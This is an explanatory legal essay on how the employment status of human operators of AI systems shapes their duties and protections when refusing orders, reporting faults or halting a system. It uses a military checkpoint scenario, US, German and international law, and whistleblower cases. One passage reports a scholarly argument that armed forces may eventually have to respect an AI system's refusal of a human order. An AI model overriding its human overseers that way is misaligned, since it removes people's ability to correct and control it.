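# Employment status of AI operators and their duties to refuse or halt systems

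## Who operates an AI system, and what it means to refuse, report or halt

An operator is a person who runs or supervises an AI system in use, or who acts on its output. Operators work for armed forces, government departments and companies, and a soldier and a contractor's employee may operate the same system on different days. An operator's status is the legal relation under which they work. It largely determines who may give them instructions and what happens if they don't follow them.

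Governments rely on operators as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which means that people can understand, override or stop a system while it is in use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm while leaving them unable to prevent it. A poor interface can cause this problem. Employment law can too, because an operator who sees that a system has gone wrong and is able to stop it may still face dismissal or a court-martial for doing so.

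Mixed workforces already use AI on a large scale. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, runs GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its people access to versions of commercial chatbots. Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, and the department counts warfighters, civilians and contractors among them. Most users presumably draft memos and work far from any weapon, but contractors also work close to operations. According to a Pentagon manual quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Contractors*, most operations need contracted support because the forces keep adding high-tech equipment while their own numbers shrink.

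### One checkpoint, four operators

To see the differences, suppose that US forces run a base abroad, where cameras cover the road to the gate and software flags approaching vehicles that it classifies as threats. Each flag appears simultaneously on an operator's screen and on the tablets of the guards at the barrier, who stop the vehicle at gunpoint and search it. The operator can cancel a single flag, or use a switch at the desk to take the software offline, after which the guards go back to judging vehicles by eye.

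Four people staff the desk in successive shifts: a soldier, a civil servant from the defence ministry, an employee of the company contracted to run the system, and a freelancer on a day rate with one of that company's subcontractors. One morning the software begins to flag ordinary vehicles, first a bread van, then a school bus, then the water tanker that comes every day. The watch officer wants no gap in coverage, and every shift gets the same message to keep the system running.

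For the soldier, that message is an order under military law, and the duty to obey does not end when the soldier stops wanting the job. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a case in *In re Grimley* (1890). John Grimley was forty when he enlisted in Boston in 1888, five years over the age limit, but he told the recruiting officer he was twenty-eight. After taking the oath, he got permission to visit his friends, stayed away, and was working as a coachman when the army arrested him for desertion. The Court held that he was still a soldier because enlistment is a contract that, like marriage, changes a person's status, and breaking the contract does not undo that change. The soldier at the desk therefore cannot escape an instruction by resigning on the spot. However, soldiers have a duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary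 understanding.

Civil servants can resign, but while they serve, their obligations come from statute and service rules, and in the United States hardly ever from a contract. In *Britt v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against an examiner at a federal banking regulator who had sued for breach of contract. He had moved to a lower grade and signed a form describing a pay cap that would apply if he was promoted again within 24 months. The agency later extended the period to 48 months, retroactively, and he missed a pay rise. He lost because federal employees generally hold their posts by appointment and have no contract to enforce unless a document specifically sets one out. The ruling sets no precedent, but it repeats a well-established principle. A civil servant who wants protection for refusing or reporting must therefore find it in a statute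 or a rule, and the employing agency can rewrite some of the rules.

The contractor's employee works for a company, and only the company has a contract with the government. Under Department of Defense rules for operations outside the United States, that contract is the only legal basis for the relationship, and only the contracting officer, the official with authority to sign, change or end it, can bind the government. Commanders may bar a contractor's employee from the base but may not direct that employee to perform tasks under the contract. *Interacting with Contractor Employees* (2019), legal guidance from the U.S. Marine Corps, is slightly looser. It allows federal employees to give the basic direction that tasks in the contract require, but not to supervise or discipline contractor employees. "Keep it running" could be read as basic direction or as an attempt to take charge of the company's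 work. On the cautious reading, the watch officer takes the request to the contracting officer, who passes it to the company, whose site manager tells the employee.

The freelancer may have no contract with anyone on the base. The department's rules define a subcontractor broadly enough to include a one-person vendor, and they require the main contract to specify which of its clauses pass down to subcontractors. But they describe contractor personnel as individuals employed by a firm, which doesn't fit a self-employed person well. In practice, the freelancer's obligations are mostly the terms the subcontractor put in their agreement, including any that the main contract required.

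One person can also hold two statuses. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Contract Support Outside the United States* (2024), someone who is both a reservist and a contractor carries a separate identity card for each role. The same person could work the checkpoint desk under military law one month and under a company's contract the next. Outside government, most operators are ordinary private employees, for instance at a bank or a hospital. Their position is roughly that of the contractor's employee, except that the state is not the customer.

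### A flag is not an order

When the software flags the bread van, no one has given an order. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Combat Orders Foundations*, a course text for new officers, defines an order as a communication that conveys instructions from a superior to a subordinate, and software is not anyone's superior. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, makes the same distinction for headquarters, where the AI recommends courses of action and the commander adopts, changes or rejects them and is responsible for the result. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes a similar process in the version of the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, that a US Army corps developed through exercises. Computer vision helps soldiers pick out targets, and a request to strike then goes to the chain of command for approval.

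Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether an AI in a robot body could ever give an order to a human combatant. A state would first have to give a machine a place in its chain of command, and there is a serious legal argument against doing so. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, point out that states and commanders cannot outsource their responsibility under the laws of war to technology, and conclude that people must keep the authority to question or override a system's recommendations.

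An operator who ignores a flag therefore disobeys no one, unless a person has ordered the operator to act on flags. Usually someone has, either aloud or in a written procedure requiring guards to treat every flagged vehicle as hostile. An officer who signs such a procedure has given an order that applies to whichever vehicles the software flags. At the checkpoint, the operator would have to refuse the instruction to keep the system running. Because that instruction doesn't specify a vehicle or a victim, its illegality, if it is illegal at all, is much harder to see than that of an order to shoot at the school bus.

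The legal line is less clear in practice. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* describes decision-support systems as influencing human decision-makers, partly by narrowing the options they see, without formally replacing them. According to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*, operators and commanders should generally verify AI-generated targets themselves. But a guard who sees a red box on a tablet and has ten seconds to decide may treat it as an order, whatever the manual calls it.

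An odd flag does not prove a fault, either. Simpson's title refers to a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo made a move that it estimated a human had a one-in-10,000 chance of playing. The move baffled expert commentators but later looked decisive. Simpson expects military systems to produce recommendations like this, which look wasteful or dangerous but turn out to be right, so that a commander who overrules them gives up an advantage. The watch officer could likewise argue that the software may have detected something about how low the bread van sits on its axles. But guards can open a van and look, and the argument is weak after a dozen searches that turn up bread. On the first morning, though, an operator who wants to stop the system does not know whether it is broken, so it matters a good deal how the law treats an honest mistake.

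### Refusing, reporting and halting

An operator refuses by declining to carry out an instruction, so refusing concerns the operator's own conduct. Reporting passes information to someone who may be able to act on it, while the system keeps running. Halting stops the system for everybody, including people who want it to continue. Gaube and colleagues group halting a process, flagging a case and escalating a decision as intervention. That grouping is sensible for a designer, but the person intervening needs a different permission for each action.

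How much a refusal achieves depends on how the system is built. Simpson distinguishes a human "in" the loop, whose explicit authorisation the system needs before it engages a target, from a human "on" the loop, who monitors the system and can step in. An operator in the loop can prevent an engagement by refusing to authorise it, but an operator on the loop has to intervene, since the system otherwise carries on. The checkpoint operator is on the loop, because the flags reach the guards whether or not anyone is watching the screen.

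Refusing, reporting and halting each raise separate questions about what the operator must do, what the operator may do, whether the act has any legal effect on others, and what an employer may do to the operator afterwards. A person with a duty to refuse an order is legally obliged not to carry it out and can be punished for obeying it. A right to refuse protects a person from punishment for declining but leaves them free to obey. Both apply only to the individual, and the order still stands for whoever takes the next shift.

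A power goes further, because using it changes other people's position. The important power here is stop authority, the recognised power to halt a system on one's own judgement, without prior approval. Once an operator with stop authority takes the software offline, the guards have to work without it until someone entitled to restart it does so. A duty to halt, by contrast, requires the operator to stop the system once a set condition is met, such as a given number of false flags.

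Reports can be classified in the same way. Someone with a duty to report breaches it by staying silent. A report has power, in the strict sense, only if it obliges the recipient to do something, such as open an investigation. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids punishment, provided that both its subject and its recipient qualify.

Protection means safeguards against reprisal, which is dismissal, demotion or other harm imposed on a person for refusing or reporting. A right to refuse includes this protection by definition, but lawmakers or the parties to a contract have to add it to a duty or to stop authority.

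If the watch officer goes further and orders the soldier to direct fire at every flagged vehicle, including the school bus, the soldier has a duty to refuse. That duty doesn't give the soldier any power over the software, which stays on. A soldier who refuses a lawful order, mistakenly believing it is unlawful, can be punished for disobedience.

The civil servant writes to an inspector about the false flags. The letter does not stop the flags, but if it counts as a protected disclosure, the ministry is not allowed to demote the civil servant for sending it.

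The contractor's employee has a narrow duty to report. The Department of Defense requires contracts for these operations to oblige contractor personnel to report certain incidents under the law of war to the appropriate commander. The shooting of a driver at the barrier might well qualify, but the weeks of false flags before it probably would not. The clause that creates the duty also does not by itself stop the company from retaliating against an employee who reports. Authority to halt the system can be similarly unprotected. Suppose the company's operating manual lets whoever is on shift take the software offline, and the company loses money for every hour it stays off. The manual may still leave the company free to replace the employee with someone slower to use that authority.

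The freelancer can turn down tomorrow's shift, perhaps without breaking any rule, but this falls short of a right to refuse because the subcontractor can respond by never calling again. The freelancer can also reach the switch that halts the system. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) uses the term "causal power" for the ability to intervene in a system's processes and outputs, and the freelancer has as much of it as the soldier does. But perhaps no one has agreed that the freelancer may use the switch.

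*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles around AI systems, reserves the term "overseer" for someone with systematic preparation who is in a position to monitor operations and intervene. It excludes people who click "approve" without real judgement. Whether an operator meets this definition depends largely on what "in a position" means. If it only means being able to reach the switch, all four operators could qualify with the right training. If it also requires the authority to use the switch and some prospect of keeping one's job afterwards, whether they qualify may change from shift to shift.

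## Refusing an order under military law

Of the four people at the checkpoint desk, only the soldier ordinarily commits a crime by refusing an instruction. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the federal statute that governs US service members, defines the crimes. Article 90 makes it an offence to wilfully disobey a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer, with a maximum penalty of five years' confinement, or death in time of war. The officer must have directed the command at the soldier personally, and the soldier must have meant to defy it, not merely forgotten it.

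Article 92 is broader. It covers breaches of general orders and regulations, even by a soldier who never read them, and failure to obey any other lawful order that the soldier knew about and had a duty to follow. A soldier can be convicted under it for forgetting an order, though the maximum sentences are lower. The article also punishes dereliction of duty, which could apply to an operator who watches a system go wrong and does nothing.

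Both articles protect only lawful orders. *FAQs on refusing illegal orders* (2025), a guide for troops by members of the advocacy group Military Law Task Force (MLTF), sets out which orders are lawful. An order is lawful unless it conflicts with the Constitution, US law or a lawful order from higher up, or unless the person giving it lacked the authority. Courts-martial start by inferring that an order is lawful, unless it is patently illegal, "such as one that directs the commission of a crime". A military judge decides whether the order was lawful, normally after the soldier has obeyed or refused. A soldier can ask a civilian lawyer beforehand, but MLTF warns that the lawyer is very unlikely to have a definite answer.

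The inference that an order is lawful is hard to rebut. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he thought the war was illegal and that any order he received there would be too. Grimal and Pollard recount that he could not present that defence, because US military courts treat the decision to send troops abroad as a political question. His court-martial ended in a mistrial and he was not convicted, but he left the army with an other-than-honourable discharge, the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive.

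### Orders a soldier must refuse

Under Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d), a soldier who acted on orders has a defence to any offence, unless the soldier knew that the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it. Lieutenant William Calley argued that he had acted on orders in the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which US troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. A court-martial convicted him of murdering 22 of them, and the military's highest court upheld the verdict because anyone of ordinary understanding would have known that an order to kill unarmed captives was illegal.

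The Code contains no separate offence of obeying an illegal order. Calley's crime was murder, and the duty to refuse mattered because it meant that his orders did not excuse him. In practice, then, the duty has legal consequences only when carrying out the order would itself be a crime. An order that exceeds an officer's authority over the motor pool may be unlawful, but a soldier who follows it has usually done nothing that a court could punish. Grimal and Pollard note that "manifestly unlawful" generally refers to war crimes, such as attacks on civilians. They think this narrow scope may be fair, since most soldiers are not lawyers and could hardly make a full legal assessment of every order.

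Put together, the offences and the defence leave a US soldier in the following position.

| The order is | A soldier who obeys | A soldier who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | commits no offence by obeying | risks conviction for disobedience, even after an honest mistake about the law |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | has the obedience defence, unless the soldier knew | commits no offence, if the judge later agrees that the order was unlawful |
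| Manifestly unlawful | risks conviction for the crime ordered | commits no offence |

A soldier deciding whether to obey often can't tell a lawful order from one that is unlawful but not obviously so, and obeying is safer in both cases. A reasonable mistake about the law excuses obeying an order but not refusing one. MLTF tells troops that they have a right to refuse every illegal order, and in some cases a duty, but a soldier learns only at trial whether they had that right.

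Courts-martial may be more lenient about mistakes of fact than mistakes of law. Under Rule 916(j), an honest belief in circumstances that would have made the act innocent can be a defence, although for some offences the belief must also be reasonable. A soldier who refuses to fire on a truck because they think they see children in it has at least an argument, even if the truck turns out to hold ammunition. The argument is much weaker if the soldier sees the truck correctly but misreads the law of war. This distinction matters for operators of AI systems, whose doubts are mostly about facts.

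### The dispute over the "illegal orders" video

The difference between orders soldiers must refuse and orders they refuse at their own risk became the subject of a national argument in November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or the intelligence services, released a video addressed to the troops. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes the events in its opinion in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026). In the video, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, told service members, "You can refuse illegal orders." The lawmakers also used the word "must" elsewhere in the video.

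Both statements are correct but incomplete. The lawmakers did not say who decides whether an order is illegal, or when. They also did not name a specific order, though two operations were in dispute at the time. One was a campaign of strikes on boats that the administration accused of smuggling drugs, including a reported second strike that killed survivors clinging to the wreckage. That reported order would be easy to judge, because the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives firing on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order. The other was the deployment of the National Guard to American cities, where even MLTF, which is critical of such deployments, concedes that legal technicalities make it difficult to tell whether an order is illegal. A soldier who followed the video's advice would therefore face very different risks in the two operations.

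President Trump called the video seditious behaviour punishable by death. On 5 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly, finding that Kelly had publicly called lawful operations illegal and counselled troops to refuse related orders. Hegseth also opened proceedings that could reduce Kelly's retired rank and pay, and warned of criminal prosecution if Kelly continued. Federal prosecutors also tried to indict the six lawmakers, but a grand jury declined in February.

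Kelly sued, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon issued a preliminary injunction against the punishment. Leon reasoned that courts let the military restrict the speech of serving members because it depends on obedience and discipline. He found that no court had extended such restrictions to retired members, let alone to a retired officer who oversees the military as a senator. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Leon also thought Hegseth might have had an argument for punishing an officer still on active duty. The judge did not decide which orders troops may refuse.

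The government appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 7 May 2026. According to Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026), the three judges appeared headed for a split decision and clashed over whether Kelly had ever told troops to disobey lawful orders. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* records Judge Pan asking whether retired members must give up what they had earned to say "Don't obey illegal orders". The government's lawyer replied that retired officers who don't want the obligations of military membership must give up its benefits. Judge Henderson was more receptive to the government and, as Reason (2026) reported, pointed out that a senator's words might carry unusual weight with troops.

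The case concerned what a retired officer may say about refusing orders. A serving soldier who refused an order after watching the video could not have used the injunction as a defence at a court-martial.

### How international and German law divide the risk

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, has the opposite default to the US rule. Orders do not excuse a crime within the court's jurisdiction unless three conditions are all met: the accused had a legal obligation to obey, the accused did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Under the article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. The United States has not joined the treaty.

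Article 33 applies to civilians as well as soldiers, but its first condition is a legal obligation to obey the order. The soldier at the checkpoint has that obligation to the watch officer, but the contractor's employee usually doesn't, and so would probably fail the condition even after doing the same thing on the same instruction.

Article 33 also covers only people who obeyed orders. States once came close to protecting those who refuse. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the main modern treaty on protecting civilians in war, and Grimal and Pollard describe a 1973 draft of it that would have barred punishment for refusing an order to commit a grave breach of the Conventions. The provision failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed. International law therefore requires people to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but leaves it largely to each country to protect them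 when they do.

Germany, with its history of unconditional obedience to Hitler, gives soldiers who refuse orders more protection. Under section 11 of its Soldiers Act, a soldier does not commit disobedience by ignoring an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. A soldier must not obey an order if doing so would be a crime. One who obeys anyway is guilty only if they realised it was a crime or if this was obvious from the circumstances known to them, which is close to the American position. German law differs more from American law on mistaken refusals. A soldier who wrongly believes that an order violates human dignity or has no official purpose can escape responsibility if the mistake was unavoidable and they could not reasonably be expected to make a formal complaint instead.

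Grimal and Pollard conclude that a German soldier should apparently evaluate the reasoning behind each command, including whether the mission has a reasonable chance of success. That seems too strong. "No official purpose" more naturally describes an order to paint the colonel's fence. A poor plan still has an official purpose, and soldiers must often carry out poor plans.

### Major Pfaff and the software project

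The German court decision closest to an AI operator's position involved ordinary software. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff was working on a software project for the German armed forces when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. Pfaff believed the invasion was illegal and asked whether his work might support it. His superiors could not rule that out, so he refused to continue. A disciplinary court demoted him to captain, and he appealed.

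In June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him. As Grimal and Pollard summarise the judgment, the court considered the legality of the war questionable and held that Pfaff could rely on the freedom of conscience that Germany's constitution guarantees. Soldiers keep that freedom while serving, so Pfaff was entitled to ask for and receive a different task. The court did not need to find that the war was illegal or that writing software for the army was a crime.

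Watada and Pfaff held much the same belief about the Iraq war. Pfaff would have had an even weaker case than Watada before a US court-martial, because Watada refused to go to Iraq, while Pfaff was ordered to work on software in Germany and objected to how others might use it. No person of ordinary understanding would call an order to work on army software manifestly unlawful. The German court didn't require the order to be manifestly unlawful, because Pfaff's defence rested on the seriousness of his own moral conflict.

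Pfaff's case could only partly help an operator who distrusts a model. Pfaff objected to the purpose of the software, and presumably would have objected even if it worked perfectly. The view that a classifier is badly calibrated is a technical opinion, and a German court would want to hear why using the classifier would violate the soldier's conscience. An operator could easily explain this if the errors led to schoolchildren being held at gunpoint. Even then, the remedy is to reassign the operator, and someone else runs the system.

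### When the error is inside the model

Suppose an officer orders a strike on a truck because targeting software has classified it as a rocket launcher, but the truck is carrying irrigation pipes. The operator receives an order to destroy a rocket launcher, which is a lawful target in war, and has no reason to doubt the classification. An operator who fires hardly needs the obedience defence, because the killing was an honest mistake.

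Lawyers judge an attack by the information reasonably available to the commander at the time, so an order based on a hidden error is usually still lawful, even if the result is terrible. An operator who refuses on a hunch and turns out to be right about the error could therefore, in principle, have disobeyed a lawful order. A prosecutor seems unlikely to bring that case, but the operator has to decide before anyone knows whether there is an error.

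The duty to refuse can therefore begin only once there is some sign of the error. *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Walker-Munro's brief on Australian law, most directly addresses how strong that sign must be and how hard the operator must look for it. Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act protects a member who obeyed an unlawful order only if the member did not know, "and could not reasonably be expected to have known", that it was unlawful. This wording leaves more room than the American rule to consider what the particular member, given their training, could have found out. Walker-Munro reads the duty to disobey as requiring members to be aware that an unlawful order might come, especially where autonomous systems are involved, and to be willing to enquire. Rank, experience and whether there is an emergency affect how much enquiry is reasonable.

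On this account, an operator does not need to understand the model's internals, just as airline passengers trust an autopilot without being able to explain how it works. But soldiers should be trained in how a system reaches its recommendations and be able to take reasonable steps to validate them before anyone issues an order, for instance by checking them against a satellite image or a report from someone on the ground. Walker-Munro also warns that a system's past reliability does not guarantee its future performance.

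An operator at a screen might reasonably be expected to understand what the system's output means. For example, a confidence score of 0.94 does not necessarily mean that the target is the right one 94 times in 100. The operator might also be expected to know the conditions in which the system is known to fail, if their training covered them, and to notice when the output contradicts the camera feed. They should also know whether anyone has confirmed the target without relying on the same software. They could not reasonably be expected to find a corrupted batch of training data during a shift.

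The last of those checks is probably the most useful to a soldier, because an operator can often tell that nobody has looked for an error even when the error itself is hidden. An order to fire on a vehicle because of an unconfirmed flag, when a guard with binoculars could check it in a minute, starts to look unlawful on its face whether or not the flag is right. A US soldier who refused on that ground would be asking the military judge to extend "patently illegal" some way beyond the kind of order given at My Lai.

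Another difficulty with measuring operators against an ordinary person is that ordinary people tend to trust machines. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, recounts reports that Israeli personnel approved targets suggested by the Lavender system after about twenty seconds and treated its output as equivalent to human analysis. The Israeli military says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that the reported figures are baseless. But if most operators come to defer to such systems, a court may find that an ordinary operator would not have noticed anything wrong, and the duty to refuse will shrink as the habit spreads. The Australian test is somewhat less vulnerable to this because a court can ask what the member should have learned in training.

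### Do commanders' duties of precaution fill the gap?

Commanders have their own legal duty to check targets. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its doctrine contains similar duties. If commanders did all this properly, bad flags would rarely lead to orders, and operators could obey with a clear conscience.

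The reply is right that a commander who could have checked a flag and didn't cannot blame the software or the corporal who was watching it. In some countries the duty also extends to the operator. Grimal and Pollard quote a British manual that requires those who "plan, decide upon or execute an attack" to take all feasible measures to gather information. They find that some states word the duty more strictly than others. German and French manuals require verification of the target, while US naval doctrine calls for reasonable precautions. A German operator can therefore expect, at least on paper, that somebody has checked the target, while an American operator can expect only what was reasonable in the time available.

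A commander may have very little time to assess an AI recommendation. The article on The Cove describes a commander who receives a strike recommendation at 2.47 am from a model supplied by an ally, based on sixteen hours of surveillance by people the commander has never met. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice. The legal principles all apply, but published Australian doctrine does not yet set out how to apply them to AI recommendations, so the commander improvises a procedure. The duty to do everything feasible may require very little when verification isn't feasible.

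Commanders also depend on operators for the facts. The operator is usually the person who has seen the same classifier mistake three water tankers for rocket launchers that day. If the operator doesn't report those errors, the commander can take every precaution that seems reasonable and still order a strike on a fourth tanker. One of the article's proposals would help. Before each strike, the legal officer would ask whether the target can be distinguished as lawful on evidence held independently of the AI. Asking this aloud would give the operator a chance to speak up, and nobody present could later claim that the issue wasn't raised.

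The duty of precaution could even count against an operator who distrusts the machine. Grimal and Pollard argue that where advanced AI can reduce human error, armed forces that have it will sometimes be legally obliged to use it, and eventually to respect its refusal of a human order. On that view, a person who overrides the system has to justify doing so. Their main analogy is an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which corrects the pilot. Pilots of Boeing's 737 Max needed to be able to overrule that mechanism when it malfunctioned, and Grimal and Pollard acknowledge in a footnote that the malfunction led to the grounding of the entire fleet.

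So the precautions fill part of the gap. They place responsibility on someone with the authority to wait, and they prevent a commander from lawfully ignoring an operator's warning. But they don't protect an operator who refuses. Although a commander's failure to verify may make the order unlawful, the operator again learns whether it did only when a judge rules.

### The soldier at the desk

The checkpoint soldier has an order to keep the system running. If the watch officer is a commissioned officer and gave the order to the soldier directly, switching the software off on purpose would fall under Article 90. A court-martial would infer that the order was lawful, because it concerns a military duty and guarding the gate of a base is well within the watch officer's authority.

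The order isn't patently illegal either. Sending armed guards to a school bus frightens the people inside and could get someone hurt, but stopping and searching vehicles at the gate of a military base is not a crime. Most of the rules on precautions don't apply, because they govern attacks and a search isn't one. If there is an armed conflict, the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians still applies. That duty gives the soldier a good reason to complain, but probably not a defence for shutting the system down. A soldier who takes it offline on the first morning risks punishment and would most likely lose the case.

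The position changes if the guards may shoot. Suppose the watch officer orders them to fire on any flagged vehicle that approaches fast after dark, when nobody can see who is inside, and tells the soldier to keep sending flags. On the first night, when everyone believes the system is sound, the order might be lawful. It seems much less likely to be lawful after three weeks in which the soldier has personally cancelled forty flags on buses and bakery vans. Rule 916(d) withholds the defence of obedience to orders from a soldier who actually knew that the order was unlawful, even if someone unfamiliar with the system would have suspected nothing. A prosecutor would look to the soldier's own log of false flags for evidence of that knowledge.

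For that reason the soldier does best to speak up early. Under Australian doctrine, troops should seek clarification of an ambiguous order, which is sound advice for Americans too. The soldier can report what the software has been doing, ask whether the order still stands, and write down the answer. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act separately protects complaints to an inspector general. Once the watch officer knows about the false flags, an order to shoot at flagged vehicles without checking them is much harder to defend as a reasonable mistake, and much safer to refuse.

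Meanwhile, unless the watch officer has forbidden it, the soldier can cancel the flag on the school bus without refusing an order or stopping the software.

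## Refusing an order as a civil servant

The civil servant who takes over the checkpoint desk is still under instruction to keep the system running. To refuse and keep the job, they need to know when the law forbids the agency from punishing a refusal.

Before 1989, federal employees in the United States could hardly ever refuse an order. Under the principle of "obey now, grieve later", they had to carry out an order even if they thought it unlawful, and could file a grievance afterwards. The principle still governs most orders, including orders about machines. FedSmith (2008), a news site for federal workers, describes a postal employee named Parbs who was servicing a mail-processing machine when a supervisor told him to return it to service. He answered that she was not his direct supervisor and told her to "talk to the hand". The Postal Service disciplined him, and he lost in the Federal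 Circuit, the appeals court that hears most federal employment cases. Under the principle, a technician who thinks a machine isn't ready must still return it to service and complain later.

### The right to disobey

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 barred agencies from punishing employees for refusing an order that would require them "to violate a law" (5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D)). Lawyers call this the right to disobey. The provision creates no duty to refuse, though obeying may be a crime under another law.

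Managers had opposed a broad right to refuse orders. According to the Federal Circuit in *Rainey v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2016), an association of senior executives told Congress in 1987 that employees should obey first and challenge the order later, except in life-threatening situations. An association of federal managers warned that a right to ignore orders would upset the balance between employees and supervisors. Congress passed the provision anyway, describing it as a compromise between keeping government law-abiding and preventing insubordination.

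The meaning of "a law" remained unsettled until Timothy Rainey's case. Rainey was a contracting officer's representative at the State Department, monitoring a contractor's work on the officer's behalf. By his account, his supervisor ordered him in 2013 to tell the contractor to rehire a subcontractor it had dismissed. He refused because the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules, gives a representative no authority to change a contract or direct a contractor to act against its terms. He also relied on the department's own training course for representatives, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Rainey v. Department of State* (2015). The supervisor took away his duties as a representative, and he received a poor performance rating.

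The government gave a different account in its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*. Gershengorn, Mizer and colleagues write that the department had already reprimanded Rainey for threatening contract workers with dismissal, and that he had agreed to consult a supervisor before removing any of them. Soon afterwards he had an altercation with one of these workers. His supervisor asked him to postpone any action, and two days later Rainey reported that the contractor had fired the worker.

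No tribunal decided which account was true. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had begun a hearing in Rainey's case when the Supreme Court decided *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean, an air marshal, had disclosed information that a regulation required him to keep secret. The whistleblower statute excludes disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", but the Court held that "law" there meant only statutes, so MacLean kept his protection. The Board applied the same reading to Rainey and dismissed his appeal because, in its view, refusing to violate a regulation was not refusing to violate "a law".

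The Federal Circuit agreed. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same paragraph, so the judges inferred that "a law" meant something narrower. Rainey objected that his protection would then depend on whether Congress had put a prohibition in a statute or left an agency to write it. The court conceded that such arguments had some force but said only Congress could change the wording.

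Congress did so the next year. The Follow the Rules Act, which President Trump signed in 2017, inserted "rule, or regulation" after "law". The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform noted in its report on the bill, *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), that employees had rarely invoked the original provision. The Congressional Budget Office expected few new cases and estimated that even a 20 per cent rise in whistleblower cases would cost less than $500,000 a year.

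Rainey might have lost under the new wording too. Gershengorn and colleagues point out that he never explained exactly how passing on the order would have breached the regulation, which says only that a representative "has no authority" to do certain things. An AI operator may face the same problem, because a manual that doesn't authorise operators to override a safety check supports a refusal less strongly than one that forbids them to.

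### What an employee has to prove

An employee who relies on the right must show that there was an order, that they refused it, and that obeying would have required them to break a law, rule or regulation. They must also show that the refusal contributed to a "personnel action". The statute's list of such actions includes dismissal and any significant change in duties, so removing an operator from operating duties may qualify. If the employee proves all this, the agency must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the refusal. The Board sets out this test in *Arthur Fisher v. Department of the Interior*.

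Fisher's case shows how a claim can fail on causation. He was a realty officer who lost his job when the government closed his office. According to Midpage's summary (2023), his complaints to two oversight bodies did not help him because the official who chose to close the office had not known about them. An operator who refuses a task by letting it lapse, without telling anyone why, could have similar trouble proving causation.

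Read literally, the right to disobey protects only employees who were correct about the law. The neighbouring provision on protected disclosures covers an employee who "reasonably believes" that the information shows wrongdoing, but the right to disobey contains no such phrase. Gotbaum and O'Keefe (2026), in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, want more civil servants to use the right, but they accept that bodies such as the Board ultimately decide whether an order was lawful.

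An employee who refuses an order in the mistaken belief that it is illegal still has the ordinary protections against dismissal. The House committee cites a 1991 Board decision under which an agency must show that the employee wilfully refused an order "entitled to be obeyed". But judges have been unsympathetic to refusals based on suspicion. In *Pedeleose v. Department of Defense* (2009), the Federal Circuit considered an employee who would not take part in an agency investigation that he thought was illegal. He had not let the investigator ask any substantive questions, so he could hardly have known whether it was. The court relied on an earlier ruling that upheld discipline because the instruction was neither unlawful on its face nor a clear and direct violation of any provision. The Board may reduce a penalty if the employee made an honest mistake, but the refusal is still unprotected.

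This leaves a civil servant in a better position than a soldier, who can go to prison for the same mistake. It also makes reporting much safer than refusing. An operator who reasonably but wrongly believes a system is breaking the law is protected when reporting that belief, but may lose the job for acting on it.

### Does breaking an AI policy count?

Policy governs much of how US agencies use AI. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget sent agencies memorandum M-25-21 on using AI. It requires them to test and monitor high-impact systems, keep suitable human oversight, and stop using systems that fall short. It exempts national security systems. Suppose a manager orders a caseworker to keep acting on the output of an agency fraud-detection model that has never had the required tests. The caseworker can refuse safely only if breaking the memorandum counts as violating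 a "law, rule, or regulation".

The White House memorandum is plainly not a statute, and it didn't go through the procedure agencies normally use to issue binding regulations. It might be a "rule". That word must add something to "regulation", or Congress would have had no reason to include it. In a 2002 disclosure case, *Rusin v. Department of the Treasury*, the Board suggested that "rule" includes established or authoritative standards of conduct. A mandatory memorandum could fit that description.

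The first difficulty is that the memorandum addresses agencies, while the statute covers orders that would require "the individual" to commit a violation. A caseworker who opens the next file may be helping the agency breach its obligations without personally breaching any. The second is that an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of the memorandum's requirements, and the caseworker may not know whether a waiver exists.

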